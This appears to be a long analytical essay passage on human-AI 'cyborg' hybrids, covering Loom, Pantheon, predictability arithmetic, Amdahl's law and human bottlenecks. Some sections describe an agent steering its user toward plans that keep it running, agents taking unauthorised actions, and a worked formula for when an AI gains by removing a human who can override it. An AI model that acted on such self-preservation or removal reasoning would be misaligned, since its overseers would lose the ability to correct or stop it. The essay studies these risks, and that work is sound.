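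The origin of Loom is an example. While janus was still using AI Dungeon, a character in one of the stories mentioned a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible futures together. janus branched the story and had another character ask about it, and one branch produced an operating manual, with principles for the operator and a description of the interface. janus later built the tool. janus thinks this could not have happened without all the earlier selecting, which had brought the story into line with what janus was already thinking about. But janus could control only a limited number of the text's features at once, even though any feature could be controlled. janus says that the result seemed to contain much more than janus had put in, and that janus chose neither the story's premise nor the idea of a manual.

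One can still make the narrower claim that, in a hybrid of a person and a base model, only the person selects for an outcome. Control, as Chin and colleagues define it, also requires the person to reach that outcome reliably.

### The dispute about who is in control

The main objection came from a commenter on the post, who wrote that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. Someone who merged with a model without understanding the process might end up in control, or the machine part might, or the result might be something in between. The commenter thought only the first outcome was likely to be safe enough.

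Kees and janus had already largely conceded the point. Their post describes a significant risk that people will build systems in which the human isn't the source of agency. They explain that no one has a formal account of agency, and they would like one so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the good judgement of cyborgism researchers.

One reply to the objection was that it applies to every system with a human in the loop, and that the purpose of the research is to find designs in which the person remains fully in control. That is a fair research aim, but it means the programme's members hoped to achieve such control and could not yet demonstrate it. Another commenter accepted that losing control might be bad for the individual but saw no larger danger, since a passive model is no more of an alignment risk than other technology. A third expected no struggle between the human and the AI,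 but worried that the combination might develop goals neither had before. This commenter still thought a misaligned cyborg would be easier to deal with than a misaligned AI, because the human part limits how fast the cyborg can improve itself.

The most careful criticism came from a reader who liked the proposal. This reader thought "the human is doing the steering" captures something important but is false if stated without conditions, because steering also happens within the model's contributions. A base model can write as a character with goals, and the character then pursues them in the text. Kees and janus themselves say that a base model can take on a huge range of characters. If a user spends an hour talking with a simulated salesman, the salesman's wish to sell influences the joint thinking, even though the underlying model has no goals of its own. The user can abandon that branch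 of the text at any moment, but only if she recognises what is happening.

Researchers could partly test this by giving pairs of users the same model and opening text, asking the two users in each pair to argue for opposite conclusions, and having independent readers guess from the finished texts which user had which aim. Correct guesses would show that the users had steered the conclusion, but not what determined the aspects of the text that the users weren't paying attention to.

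### What users report

Several people in the same discussion described working this way. The commenter Flipnash described reaching a state with no barrier between thought and generated text, much as a player stops feeling the controller and treats the game character as part of the self. Flipnash warned that in this state, remarks by generated characters could hurt, the model would continue any negative line of thought the user began, and it was easy to lose sleep.

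janus had experienced the same merging and had designed interfaces to encourage it, on the principle that a good interface should be invisible. janus found that several continuations on the screen at once gave some protection, since they make it obvious that any one remark is arbitrary. Even so, janus was still affected by text that felt true, and advised only psychologically healthy and resilient people to try it. Another user had a happier experience and had never felt so completely like themselves as when their thoughts were intertwined with an AI's.

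These accounts come from a handful of volunteers on a forum, so they don't show how common such experiences are or how often they end in delusion or dependence. They bear on Musk's argument because they suggest that an AI's output can come to feel like part of oneself through an ordinary keyboard, with a model from 2020 and no implant. They also make the main objection more serious, because a user who can no longer tell the model's contributions from her own thoughts is poorly placed to report which of the two is steering.

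### Three ways the authors thought it could fail

Kees and janus list three ways the programme might fail to help, the simplest being that it doesn't speed up research enough to matter. They say most of their evidence was anecdotal. Janus admits that GPT-3 had not been a massive direct help with alignment research and had mainly been useful for learning how language models behave. One sceptical commenter would have been very surprised by a gain of even 50 per cent, because the human still limits the speed of the work.

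Work on cyborgism might also turn into work on agents. Kees and janus explain this with a missile. Its designers can make it more accurate by improving its shape or the aiming equipment, but only up to a limit set by wind and vibration. After that, they have to put a computer on board to correct the course, and the missile then does some of the steering. Many improvements to a language model likewise give it some of the steering. Records of how skilled people steer a model are especially tempting to developers, who could use them to train a model that steers itself. Kees and janus suggest collecting such records to tune models to their individual users, but warn in a footnote that this could slide into making the model more agentic.

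The main risk raised in "Cyborgism" is that tools that help people think about alignment would probably also help other researchers make AI more capable. The paper discusses avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, but acknowledges that these barriers would be least effective for the methods that worked best. It says the researchers would have to be willing to restrict access or shut the project down if the risks became too great.

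The second possibility matters most for control because it could happen without anyone deciding on it. Each step would make the tool a little more useful and leave the person with a little less to do.

### From Loom to Pantheon

According to ukc10014, participants in two training programmes for AI safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, worked on cyborgism during 2023. For the longer term, Kees and janus imagined models tuned to each user, groups of people who share their personal models to form "hiveminds", and prompts that use recordings of brain activity as well as text. In a hivemind, no particular person would be "the human" who steers.

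The project next produced another writing tool. In *Pantheon Interface* (2024), Kees and the software engineer Sofia Vanhanen describe a program in which the user types out a train of thought, one short thought at a time, while AI characters called daemons add questions and comments. The user can ignore them and keep writing. Pantheon was meant to reverse the usual arrangement, in which a person prompts an AI.

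The user of Pantheon does far better on bits than the user of Loom, because she writes the whole train of thought herself. But the daemons' questions are meant to make her think in ways she otherwise wouldn't, so they influence its direction without adding any text. A person can evidently be led while writing all of a text, or choose its direction while writing only 1 per cent of it.

Pantheon also let the daemons do the choosing, which is the user's job in Loom. Each default daemon generates a long list of possible comments and narrows it down to one, and the user sees only that one unless she opens the log. A tester who looked at the logs thought that many of the discarded questions were better than the chosen ones, and Kees and Vanhanen had often thought the same. They had told the daemons to favour surprising comments to avoid repetition, and this removed obvious but useful questions.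 Users could correct this minor fault by editing the instructions, but it shows how easily the choosing can pass from the person to the model, even in a tool made by someone who had argued against that.

Kees and Vanhanen ended up using base models much less than they had intended. Their prompts gave base models interesting personalities, but the personalities degraded into nonsense when the models were given a real user's writing, which looked nothing like the prompt. The daemons therefore run on chat models, which developers have trained to be assistants. The base model only predicts the user's next thought and displays the prediction while she types.

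Pantheon's makers moved on to other projects, as they had expected. Vanhanen co-founded Mosaic Labs and still works on new interfaces for language models. Kees wrote about Google DeepMind research on using AI to improve group discussions. janus joined Anima Labs, a nonprofit whose research topics include models' drives towards self-preservation and rankings of their preferences and values. Listing these topics doesn't prove that models have such drives, but studying them is a large departure from a proposal that depended on the model having no preferences.

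### When the model is an agent

By 2026 the leading AI companies were training their main models to work as agents, and few people used anything else. Developers still normally make a base model before they train an assistant or agent from it, but base models are no longer what most people mean by an AI. This shift undermines cyborgism in two ways.

One is that the branches become more alike. *Generative AI mode collapse*, also from Gwern's website, describes how models lose much of the variety in their output when developers train them on people's preferences. If five continuations contain only two different answers, worded differently, choosing among them supplies at most 1 bit, so 20 such choices supply at most 20 bits instead of 46. If all five give the same answer, the user chooses only the wording.

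The other is that the model's proposals now come from a system that developers have trained to achieve goals. An agent that has learned to prefer plans that keep it running might offer its user five plans that all do so. She can choose among five such plans 20 times, supplying her full 46 bits, without ever affecting whether the agent keeps running, which is the one point on which they disagree. When a base model leaves out an option, the omission is an accident of the training text and more sampling may turn the option up, but an agent may leave it out because it has learned to prefer others, and more sampling might not help.

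A defender could answer that people should go back to base models for work where control matters. They still can, but ukc10014 acknowledged in 2023 that a person with a base model might be considerably less productive than an agent working alone. The defender could instead say that an agent's goals do no harm if they match the user's, and Kees and janus agree that this poses no immediate problem. But then the user needs an aligned agent before she can safely think with it, and Kees and janus proposed cyborgism to help people find out how to build one.

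## The view that human emotions and rivalries make a hybrid harder to forecast

Some writers expect the person in a hybrid to behave erratically, whereas cyborgism's supporters rely on the person to correct the model when it drifts off course. People lose their tempers, change their minds and hold grudges, and these writers fear that someone closely joined to a powerful AI would still do these things, with far greater effect.

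None of them sets out the whole argument, but their versions combine into four steps:

1. What people want shifts with their mood and circumstances.
2. People compete with one another, hide their intentions and retaliate.
3. An AI extends what a person can do and makes it harder for anyone else to restrain that person.
4. So a hybrid is as changeable as its human member, and its changes have larger consequences.

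Gizmodo's half-joking article *Why Cyborgs and Mutants are More Likely to Kill Us than Robots* makes a crude version of this argument. It claims that posthumans, people who have changed themselves until they are no longer strictly human, would still compete with everyone else for land, food, water and nice houses, whereas an AI could move to the Moon. Posthumans would also despise ordinary people for resembling what they used to be, and would want revenge for how ordinary people had treated them. Chatham House's *Combining AI's Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019) is serious and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that people care about their own survival, while nobody has shown that an AI would, so the real threat is a rapidly self-improving AI combined with self-centred human nature.

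Both articles assume that an AI by itself would want rather little. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for keeping advanced AI safe, gives a reason to doubt this. It describes the argument that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so an AI could seek both without valuing either for its own sake. If that is right, taking the person out of a hybrid would remove the spite, but the AI would still compete for resources.

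niplav's worry is about power. An attempt to make people superintelligent would probably succeed with only a small group, and its members might become "drunk with power". They might also be unable to cope with an *ontological crisis*, which is the discovery that the world isn't made of the things one's values were about. Even so, niplav thinks such people would be less dangerous than a superintelligent AI.

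In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that people who control an AI may give it contradictory or malevolent orders, and that an AI which makes the decisions itself leaves people without control, so "neither option provides control and safety". This follows only if safety means complete safety, which is what Yampolskiy means, because he thinks partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. But his argument doesn't help someone choose between a hybrid and an AI working alone, because it rejects both.

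The third step, about outside restraint, has some support. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that no society has found a reliable way to give people the values it wants them to have. Most members of cults eventually leave, and even dictatorships meet widespread resistance when they try to remake their citizens. Where societies do succeed, they rely partly on rewards and punishments, which might fail against an AI that had become vastly more powerful than everyone else. The same would presumably be true of a person who had gained that much power from an AI. *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence* (2021) adds that when people and AI continually change each other, a "safety valve" is harder to install than in nuclear power or cloning. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

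Sotala and Yampolskiy still list merging among the more promising approaches for the medium term, and they think uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers, might help to control unsafe AI. But they warn that a research team running at high speed as uploads would have tremendous power and would need to be extremely trustworthy.

### Attacking others and being open to attack

People can be "adversarial" in two senses: they can act against others, as a fraudster does, or have weaknesses that others can exploit, as the fraudster's victim does. The second sense is closer to how machine-learning researchers use the word. They define an *adversarial example* as an input designed to make a system fail, such as a photograph of a panda altered slightly so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon.

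Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, applied this idea to people in two December 2018 posts listed in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*. He argued that designers shouldn't assume people are safe and worry only about the AI they add. People's values developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range their judgements might be little better than random. He asked readers to imagine a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures who seem to have feelings, and to consider whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether saving it first helps if nobody ever intends to resume it. Most people's instincts are no help with these questions. *Human safety problem* quotes a description of the human being as a "really badly designed AI" that is "full of security holes".

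The two senses call for different protection. An employer who fears that an employee will misuse an AI should limit what the employee can do with it, while an employer who fears that someone will trick the employee should limit who can reach them. The two senses also affect predictability differently. To exploit someone, a fraudster has to predict how that person will react to flattery or panic. The victim can therefore be very predictable to the fraudster but baffling to colleagues, who don't know about the attack and see only the change in behavior. An AI that influences its own user might be in the same position as the fraudster.

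Rivalry also has mixed effects. A poker player who bets heavily only with strong cards soon stops winning money, so good players vary their play. Anyone with rivals has a similar reason to be unpredictable. But poker programs also randomise their bets, so this unpredictability comes from competition and not from human nature. The threat of retaliation can even make people easier to forecast, because many keep agreements to avoid it.

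Wei Dai suggested that an AI could learn from real people but treat what they want as evidence of what they would want after careful reflection in safe surroundings. Such an AI wouldn't act on a user's bad mood, but it would have the same drawback as Yampolskiy's car that drives its passenger to the gym, because it would sometimes go against what the user wants.

### Whether the human half would stay human

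Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, worries that the human half of a hybrid would not stay human, whereas the worry so far has been that it would keep its human emotions and rivalries.

Warwick has more first-hand experience of connecting a human to machines than most people who write about it. Surgeons implanted an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his arm, although he had no medical need for it. Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, describes using the implant to control a robotic hand over the internet between Columbia University in New York and Reading in England, and feeling the force on its fingertips as stimulation of the nerve. He also received distance readings from an ultrasonic sensor and exchanged telegraph-like signals with his wife's nervous system.

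In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), Warwick had already raised the possibility that cyborgs would act against humanity's interests. In the later article he asks whether someone with a part-machine brain could keep to traditional human morals, and whether such people would come to regard ordinary humans as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees. He raises these questions because moral decisions would no longer come from a purely human brain. He also expects the brain to be connected to a network, which would compromise the person's autonomy.

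Warwick's experiments can't settle this, because his implant was in his arm, no AI was involved, and he doesn't report any change in his own morals. He also concedes that people already rely heavily on digital technology and that, for the most part, things have stayed the same. Levy goes further in *Cyborgs-R-Us*, arguing that neither the fear nor the excitement about cyborgs is justified, because people's mental abilities already depend as much on the world they have altered as on their unaided brains. His argument works well against the claim that any merger would destroy human nature, but less well against the claim that a particular device might change a particular person's values.

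Sotala and Yampolskiy think an artificial brain extension might leave a person's values roughly as they were if it worked like the rest of the brain and joined it gradually. But computer programs very unlike a brain could change how the original brain worked, and even smaller differences might produce "cyborg values". They also cite the idea that if employers copied the uploaded workers they liked best, most uploads would soon be ones that accepted being copied, or even deleted, as long as another copy survived. Some writers they cite predict war between genetically engineered posthumans and everyone else.

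An observer who expects a hybrid to have moods can draw on what people have learned about one another over thousands of years. But if the hybrid has acquired unfamiliar values, that knowledge would mislead the observer, and even steady behaviour could come as a surprise.

### When a person adds more variation than they remove

Whether a moody person makes a hybrid less predictable depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a company lets an AI offer customers discounts. The discounts average 10 per cent, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 4, so a typical discount is about 2 percentage points away from 10. The company then gives the AI a human partner, who rejects its odder offers but is more generous on good days than on bad ones.

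Let Y be the discount and H the person's state when the offer goes out. The law of total variance divides the variation in Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|H)] + Var(E[Y|H])

The first part is the variation left over when the person's state stays the same, averaged over all the states. The second is how much the average discount moves when the state changes. Call them leftover variation and mood variation. If the partner's pruning reduces the leftover variation from 4 to 1, the result depends on how moody the partner is:

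| | Leftover variation | Mood variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AI with a fairly steady partner | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI with a moody partner | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The discounts are more predictable with the steady partner than with the AI alone, and less predictable with the moody one. If each partner has only two moods, equally common, the steady partner's discounts average about 11.4 per cent on good days and 8.6 on bad days, and the moody partner's about 12.2 and 7.8. The two effects cancel out when the mood variation is 3, the amount that the pruning removed. The cyborgists and their critics could therefore agree about how people behave and still disagree about whether moods add more variation than pruning removes.

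The total also depends on who is forecasting. A customer on the telephone faces the moody partner's full variance of 6. A colleague who can see what sort of day the partner is having faces only the leftover variance of 1, and so finds the hybrid far more predictable than the AI alone. A forecaster who can anticipate more than 40 per cent of the mood variance will also find the hybrid easier to predict, because less than 3 of the 5 remains, which brings the total below the AI's 4.

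This calculation assumes that people prune equally well in every mood, which favors the human partner. If the steady partner instead prunes carefully on good days and not at all on bad ones, the leftover variation is 1 on half the days and 4 on the other half, or 2.5 on average. Adding a mood variation of 2 brings the total to 4.5, so the partner slightly increases the overall variation.

The fourth step of the argument was that AI enlarges the effects of human changeability. If 100 moody salespeople, each with a separate AI, make one offer each and their moods are independent, the good and bad days mostly cancel out. The variance of the average discount is then (1 + 5)/100 = 0.06. If one moody salesperson instead directs 100 AI agents, the agents' leftover variation still cancels out as long as they vary independently, but all 100 offers share one person's mood. The variance is therefore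 1/100 + 5 = 5.01, more than 80 times as large.

This seems to be the best argument for the fourth step. An AI could make decisions harder to forecast without making anyone moodier, simply by letting one person's mood affect decisions that used to depend on many people's. niplav's small group of superintelligent people would be an extreme example. But the calculation is more an argument against concentrating decisions in one person than against hybrids as such, and a company could deal with the problem by having several people direct the agents.

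### How consistent people are

The numbers above are invented. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, is the best-known collection of real ones, and it presents evidence that professionals disagree about identical cases far more than their employers suppose. In one study, an insurance company had its underwriters price the same cases separately. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent.

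In another study, 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average prison term was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years over the same offender. About half of the variance between judges on a single case arose because some judges were harsher overall, so an observer who knew a judge's general severity could have allowed for it. The other half arose because judges reacted differently to particular cases. Nobody can tell how much of that half was due to mood, since each judge sentenced each offender only once.

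Asking the same person twice is a better test. Kahneman and other colleagues reported in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their figures differed by 71 per cent on average. Not all of this variation comes from mood, since people also forget things, get tired and guess.

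Eren and Mocan isolated an effect of emotion on sentencing in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018). They compared juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of the state university's football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it had been expected to win, but unexpected wins had no effect. The law required the judges to set their feelings aside, and the games had nothing to do with their cases.

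These findings support the first step of the argument, but they don't show that mood is the main source of human unpredictability. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein conclude that people are more like themselves yesterday than like someone else today. Knowing who the human member of a hybrid is may therefore help a forecaster more than knowing how that person is feeling. An organisation whose staff take turns with the same AI will be harder to forecast than one where the same person always uses it.

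Research on clinical judgement counts against keeping people in a hybrid for the sake of consistency. In the 1960s the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to the past judgements of clinical psychologists, and found that the formulas generally diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they imitated. A formula always gives the same answer to the same case. So an AI that copied a person's usual judgement might do better than the person, at least on cases like those it had copied.

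AI can also help observers to predict the people themselves. Binz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took Llama, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on people whose choices it had not seen. Centaur beat the specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. On average it gave the choice that a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. (These are geometric means, worked out from the published scores.)

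That is a real improvement, but it leaves a lot unexplained, even in laboratory games where people press one of a few keys. Critics doubt that Centaur has learned much about how people think. When Liu and Ding replaced the task instructions with an order to choose the same letter every time, the model often still predicted what people had done in the original experiment. A forecaster needs accuracy more than understanding, so this may not matter for familiar tasks. It would matter a great deal for a hybrid in a situation no experiment had covered. Wei Dai expects human judgement to fail in such situations too.

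### How consistent AI models are

The comparison also depends on how erratic the AI is when it works alone. AI agents took several unauthorised actions during 2026, so the alternative to an emotional hybrid is a machine that doesn't always follow instructions.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured part of this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same task repeatedly and separated two kinds of error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has a *bias* of 3 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average but has a variance of 9. The average squared error is 9 in both cases, because

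error = bias² + variance.

They defined *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 per cent and the second scores 100 per cent.

The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. Incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are random rather than systematic, so it can rise as the model improves if its systematic errors fall faster than its random ones. The tests used models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken.

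If the pattern still holds, it helps the case for a human partner, because an AI's own variation would be largest on long, difficult tasks, and pruning could remove the most there. Random errors are also easier to catch than systematic ones, since a person can run the task again and see whether the answer changes. But a computer can do this too, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining several runs reduced the variance with no person involved. Nobody seems to have settled the matter by measuring the two parts of the variance for the same task with and without a human partner.

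Defenders of hybrids can add that a language model has some human traits even without a human partner, because it learns from text written by people who boast, panic, bluff and take offence. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety on a scale from 20 to 80. It scored about 31 at first, about 68 after descriptions of traumatic events, and about 44 when relaxation exercises followed the descriptions.

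The scores show that GPT-4's answers depended on what it had just read, somewhat as a person's depend on the day they have had. The table above gave the AI a mood variation of zero, which may have been too low. But the scores don't show that GPT-4 felt anything, and a change in questionnaire answers needn't change how a model does its work. An engineer can also clear the model's context and start again, which nobody can do with a person.

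### Deep brain stimulation

An implant could alter the person's moods as well as transmit the effects of those moods. The nearest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and a device sends electrical pulses through them. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease. The device acts directly on the brain, although no AI gives the patient advice.

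In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history. When her doctors ran current through one contact of an electrode implanted in her brain, she began to cry within seconds and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling disappeared less than 90 seconds after they switched the current off. Another contact on the same electrode relieved her Parkinson's symptoms without this effect.

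Leentjens and colleagues (2004) reported a harder case, in which a 62-year-old man became manic under stimulation. Changing the settings and his medication didn't solve the problem. The device let him move, but he was mentally competent only when it was off and he was bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on, which meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

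A forecaster would have predicted this man's behaviour better from the position of a switch than from his character. So an implant can make a person easier to predict for whoever knows its settings and harder for everyone else. Whoever controls the settings can also control the person's mood in a way no ordinary employer can.

These are single cases, and researchers dispute how common such changes are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), reviewed more than 1,500 articles on DBS and changes to personality, identity or the self. They found a growing number of theoretical papers about these changes but very few studies that had collected evidence of them. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can themselves cause depression, impulsiveness and compulsive gambling, so it is hard to tell which changes the electrodes cause. Still, some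 patients say they no longer feel like themselves, and the lack of good studies doesn't show that they are mistaken.

The best trial evidence, unlike the famous cases, suggests that implants can reduce mood variation. Lhommée and colleagues (2018) analysed the behaviour of 251 patients randomly assigned in a trial to stimulation with medication or to medication alone. Over two years, mood swings diminished in the stimulated group compared with the other group, perhaps because the stimulated patients needed less medication. But their implants were designed to treat a disease and were tested in carefully selected patients. The result is therefore weak evidence about a device designed to help healthy people think faster, whose makers might not measure its effects on mood at all.

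### What emotions and social ties contribute

People who lack normal emotional reactions don't become calm and consistent. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) studied patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which links choices to feelings. The patients drew cards from four packs. Two packs paid large prizes but lost money over time, while the other two paid smaller prizes and made a profit. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad pack, often before they could explain what was wrong with it, and switched to the good ones. The patients didn't have this reaction and kept choosing badly, some even after they had worked out which packs were bad.

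Later researchers have questioned whether the healthy players really knew so little when they began to choose well. But Fellows and Farah (2007) found that patients with damage to the same brain region also had trouble with a much simpler task, saying which of two foods, colours or famous people they preferred. They contradicted themselves more often than other people did, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Feelings apparently help to keep preferences stable, so a hybrid that bypassed its human member's emotions might be less predictable than one that did not.

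Emotions can also stop people from following a bad argument. One reader answered Wei Dai that instincts are the safety check and reflection is the dangerous part. A grand theory may imply that killing a class of people will bring about a golden age, while the theorist still feels that killing so many people is wrong. Wei Dai replied that gut feelings come from too narrow a range of experience to be reliable outside it, and he came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other. That seems right, and it means the human half of a hybrid is most valuable when it is free to object to what the AI has just persuaded it of.

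People are also more familiar than AI. Someone who has lived among people for 40 years has a fair idea of what makes them angry and what calms them down. niplav expects trustworthiness in new situations to decline roughly in order from ordinary humans, through people with implants and uploads, to AI systems that merely imitate people. A hybrid's human member also has a family, a job, a reputation and a body that a court can send to prison, whereas an AI agent has none of these to lose.

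A hybrid's familiar human qualities are less reassuring the more power its AI provides. Fear of prison restrains an accountant who could use an AI to cheat on taxes. It would hardly restrain someone whose AI could defeat the police, and that person would still have the human traits that make others nervous about giving anyone so much power.

Finally, a predictable system can be more dangerous than an unpredictable one. If the AI in the earlier example gave every customer a 100 per cent discount, its variance would be zero and the company would go bankrupt. An unexpected decision can also be the right one. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. A more predictable officer would have told his superiors that an attack was under way, but Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, had a feeling that something was wrong and reported a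 false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. The alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds, not rocket exhaust.

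## The view that the human part would soon stop mattering

The hopes and fears described so far both assume that the person in a hybrid keeps affecting what it does. Some writers expect that effect to fade as AI improves. If they are right, the hybrid would end up behaving like the AI inside it, so neither the control gained by merging nor the erratic behavior caused by the person's moods would last long.

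People who hold this view give three arguments for it. First, the person becomes too slow to be worth including. Second, a brain link gives people a fixed advantage, while the AI keeps improving. Third, an AI with different goals has a reason to get rid of anyone who can interfere with it.

### The person as a bottleneck

*On Controllability of AI* treats the cyborg as a fifth type of control, after four ways a self-driving car might respond to its passenger. Yampolskiy accepts that adding a narrow AI to a person may help at first. But he assumes that AI keeps improving while the human brain stays as it is, so the person eventually becomes "nothing but a bottleneck" and is removed, either explicitly or implicitly. The removal is explicit if a company deletes the approval step from its software, and implicit if the step remains but the employee approves everything because there is no time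 to read it.

niplav explains when this would happen. As long as the AI is worse than the person at most of the work, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once it is better, the person limits the pair, partly by thinking more slowly and partly because the AI has to translate increasingly alien ideas into human concepts. Pairs might then lose out to AI systems working alone. The Conversation imagines machines making medical decisions that no human team could fathom, and asks what role the human brain would have left.

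Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher whose view Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, argues that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant. In his view, the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI.

Even Kurzweil, who recommends merging, has conceded that the human part would soon stop mattering. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed with Hawking that people should connect their brains directly to computers, but expected this to keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of the century. After that, he wrote, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hybrid brain would be "99.999…% nonbiological" and the biological portion would be "pretty trivial". This doesn't alarm him, because he sees AI as derived from human intelligence and thinks people can shape it to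 reflect their values, if they can agree on what those are.

However, the size of the human part is a poor measure of how much it controls. A lorry driver supplies almost none of the force that moves the lorry, but decides where it goes. The argument from speed is harder to answer, since a driver who took a minute to react couldn't steer on a motorway.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing, which Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computers inspired in the 1960s, shows how much a slow part holds back a fast one. Suppose a job used to take 1 unit of time. AI can do a share p of it s times faster, and the remaining share, 1 − p, must still pass through a person who works at the old speed. The job now takes

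(1 − p) + p/s,

so the overall speed-up is

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

As the AI gets faster, p/s shrinks towards zero, and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If 10 per cent of the work must pass through a person, no AI can make the whole job more than ten times faster. If 1 per cent must, the limit is a hundred times.

| Share that passes through a person | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Limit |
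|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The formula also shows why the pressure to cut the human share would grow over time. If 10 per cent of a company's work passes through staff and the AI is only twice as fast as they are, the company works 1.8 times as fast as before. Making the AI ten times faster would raise that to 6.9, while halving the human share would raise it only to 1.9, so the company should spend its money on better AI.

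If the AI is already 100 times faster than the staff, making it ten times faster again would raise the company's speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9, while halving the human share would raise it to 16.8. The staff still do the same tenth of the original work, but that tenth now takes up 92 per cent of the time. Even managers who had nothing against keeping people in the loop would notice that the staff were causing the delay, and so would their competitors.

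Sotala and Yampolskiy gave examples of this pressure in 2015. High-frequency trading programs made decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve them. The US military wanted to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person had to order an attack, to "on the loop", where a person supervised and stepped in if something went wrong. Operators of some missile-defence systems had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

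Amdahl's law exaggerates the pressure to leave people out in some cases. It assumes that people and AI take turns, but ten reviewers can check ten pieces of work at once, and a person can check yesterday's work while the AI does today's. Other parts of the work can be slow too. If a person's work takes up 10 per cent of a research project's time and waiting for an experiment that can't be sped up takes another 20 per cent, AI can make the project at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times faster. Giving all the person's work to the AI would raise that limit only to 5. A company therefore gains less by leaving people out when the rest of the process is slow.

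### A fixed advantage over an improving AI

niplav's main objection to brain implants is that an AI's progress would cancel the fixed advantage that they give supervisors. One can work out how long that advantage would last. Let H be the supervisor's unaided ability, k the factor by which the implant multiplies it, and A the ability of the AI. If supervising gets harder in proportion to A, the supervisor keeps up as long as

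kH ≥ A.

If A doubles every T months, the implant postpones the moment when the supervisor falls behind by T × log₂(k) months.

According to *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, the length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. If supervising became harder at the same rate, an implant that doubled a supervisor's ability would offset about four months of that increase. A tenfold improvement would offset about 13 months, and a hundredfold improvement only about 27.

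These figures are only illustrations, because the difficulty of supervising a task may not grow in proportion to its length. Checking work is often easier than doing it, as with a completed sudoku. If the difficulty of supervising rose only with the square root of the AI's ability, each gain would last twice as long but would still be temporary.

The argument would not hold if k grew along with A, for instance because the supervisor used AI tools that improved as fast as the AI they inspected. That might well work, but the supervisor would then have to trust the tools. niplav thinks faster supervision should supplement a real solution to alignment, and points out that most arguments for implants assume there isn't one.

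### An AI's reason to remove the person

According to niplav, a maximiser would do better without a person who can override it, because that person will sometimes block a plan that would serve its goal. The maximiser could remove the override by killing the person, persuading them to give it up, or controlling their decisions through an implant that writes to the brain.

Whether removal is worthwhile for the AI depends on what it would cost. Let q be the chance that the person blocks a plan, L the loss to the AI's goal if they do, c the cost of removing them (including the risk of getting caught), and v the value of whatever the person contributes to the goal. Removal pays if

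qL > c + v.

Suppose the person has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a plan worth 100 units, so that qL is 10. If removing the person would use up 4 units and the person contributes 8, the AI does better to keep them. If the AI improves until the person contributes only 1, the AI does better to remove them, even though they are no more likely to block the plan than before. The bottleneck argument therefore strengthens this one, because the AI loses little by removing a person who contributes little.

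Sotala and Yampolskiy question the hope that trade would protect humans, which rests on the fact that two parties can gain from exchange even when one of them is better at everything. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived. The horses could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed.

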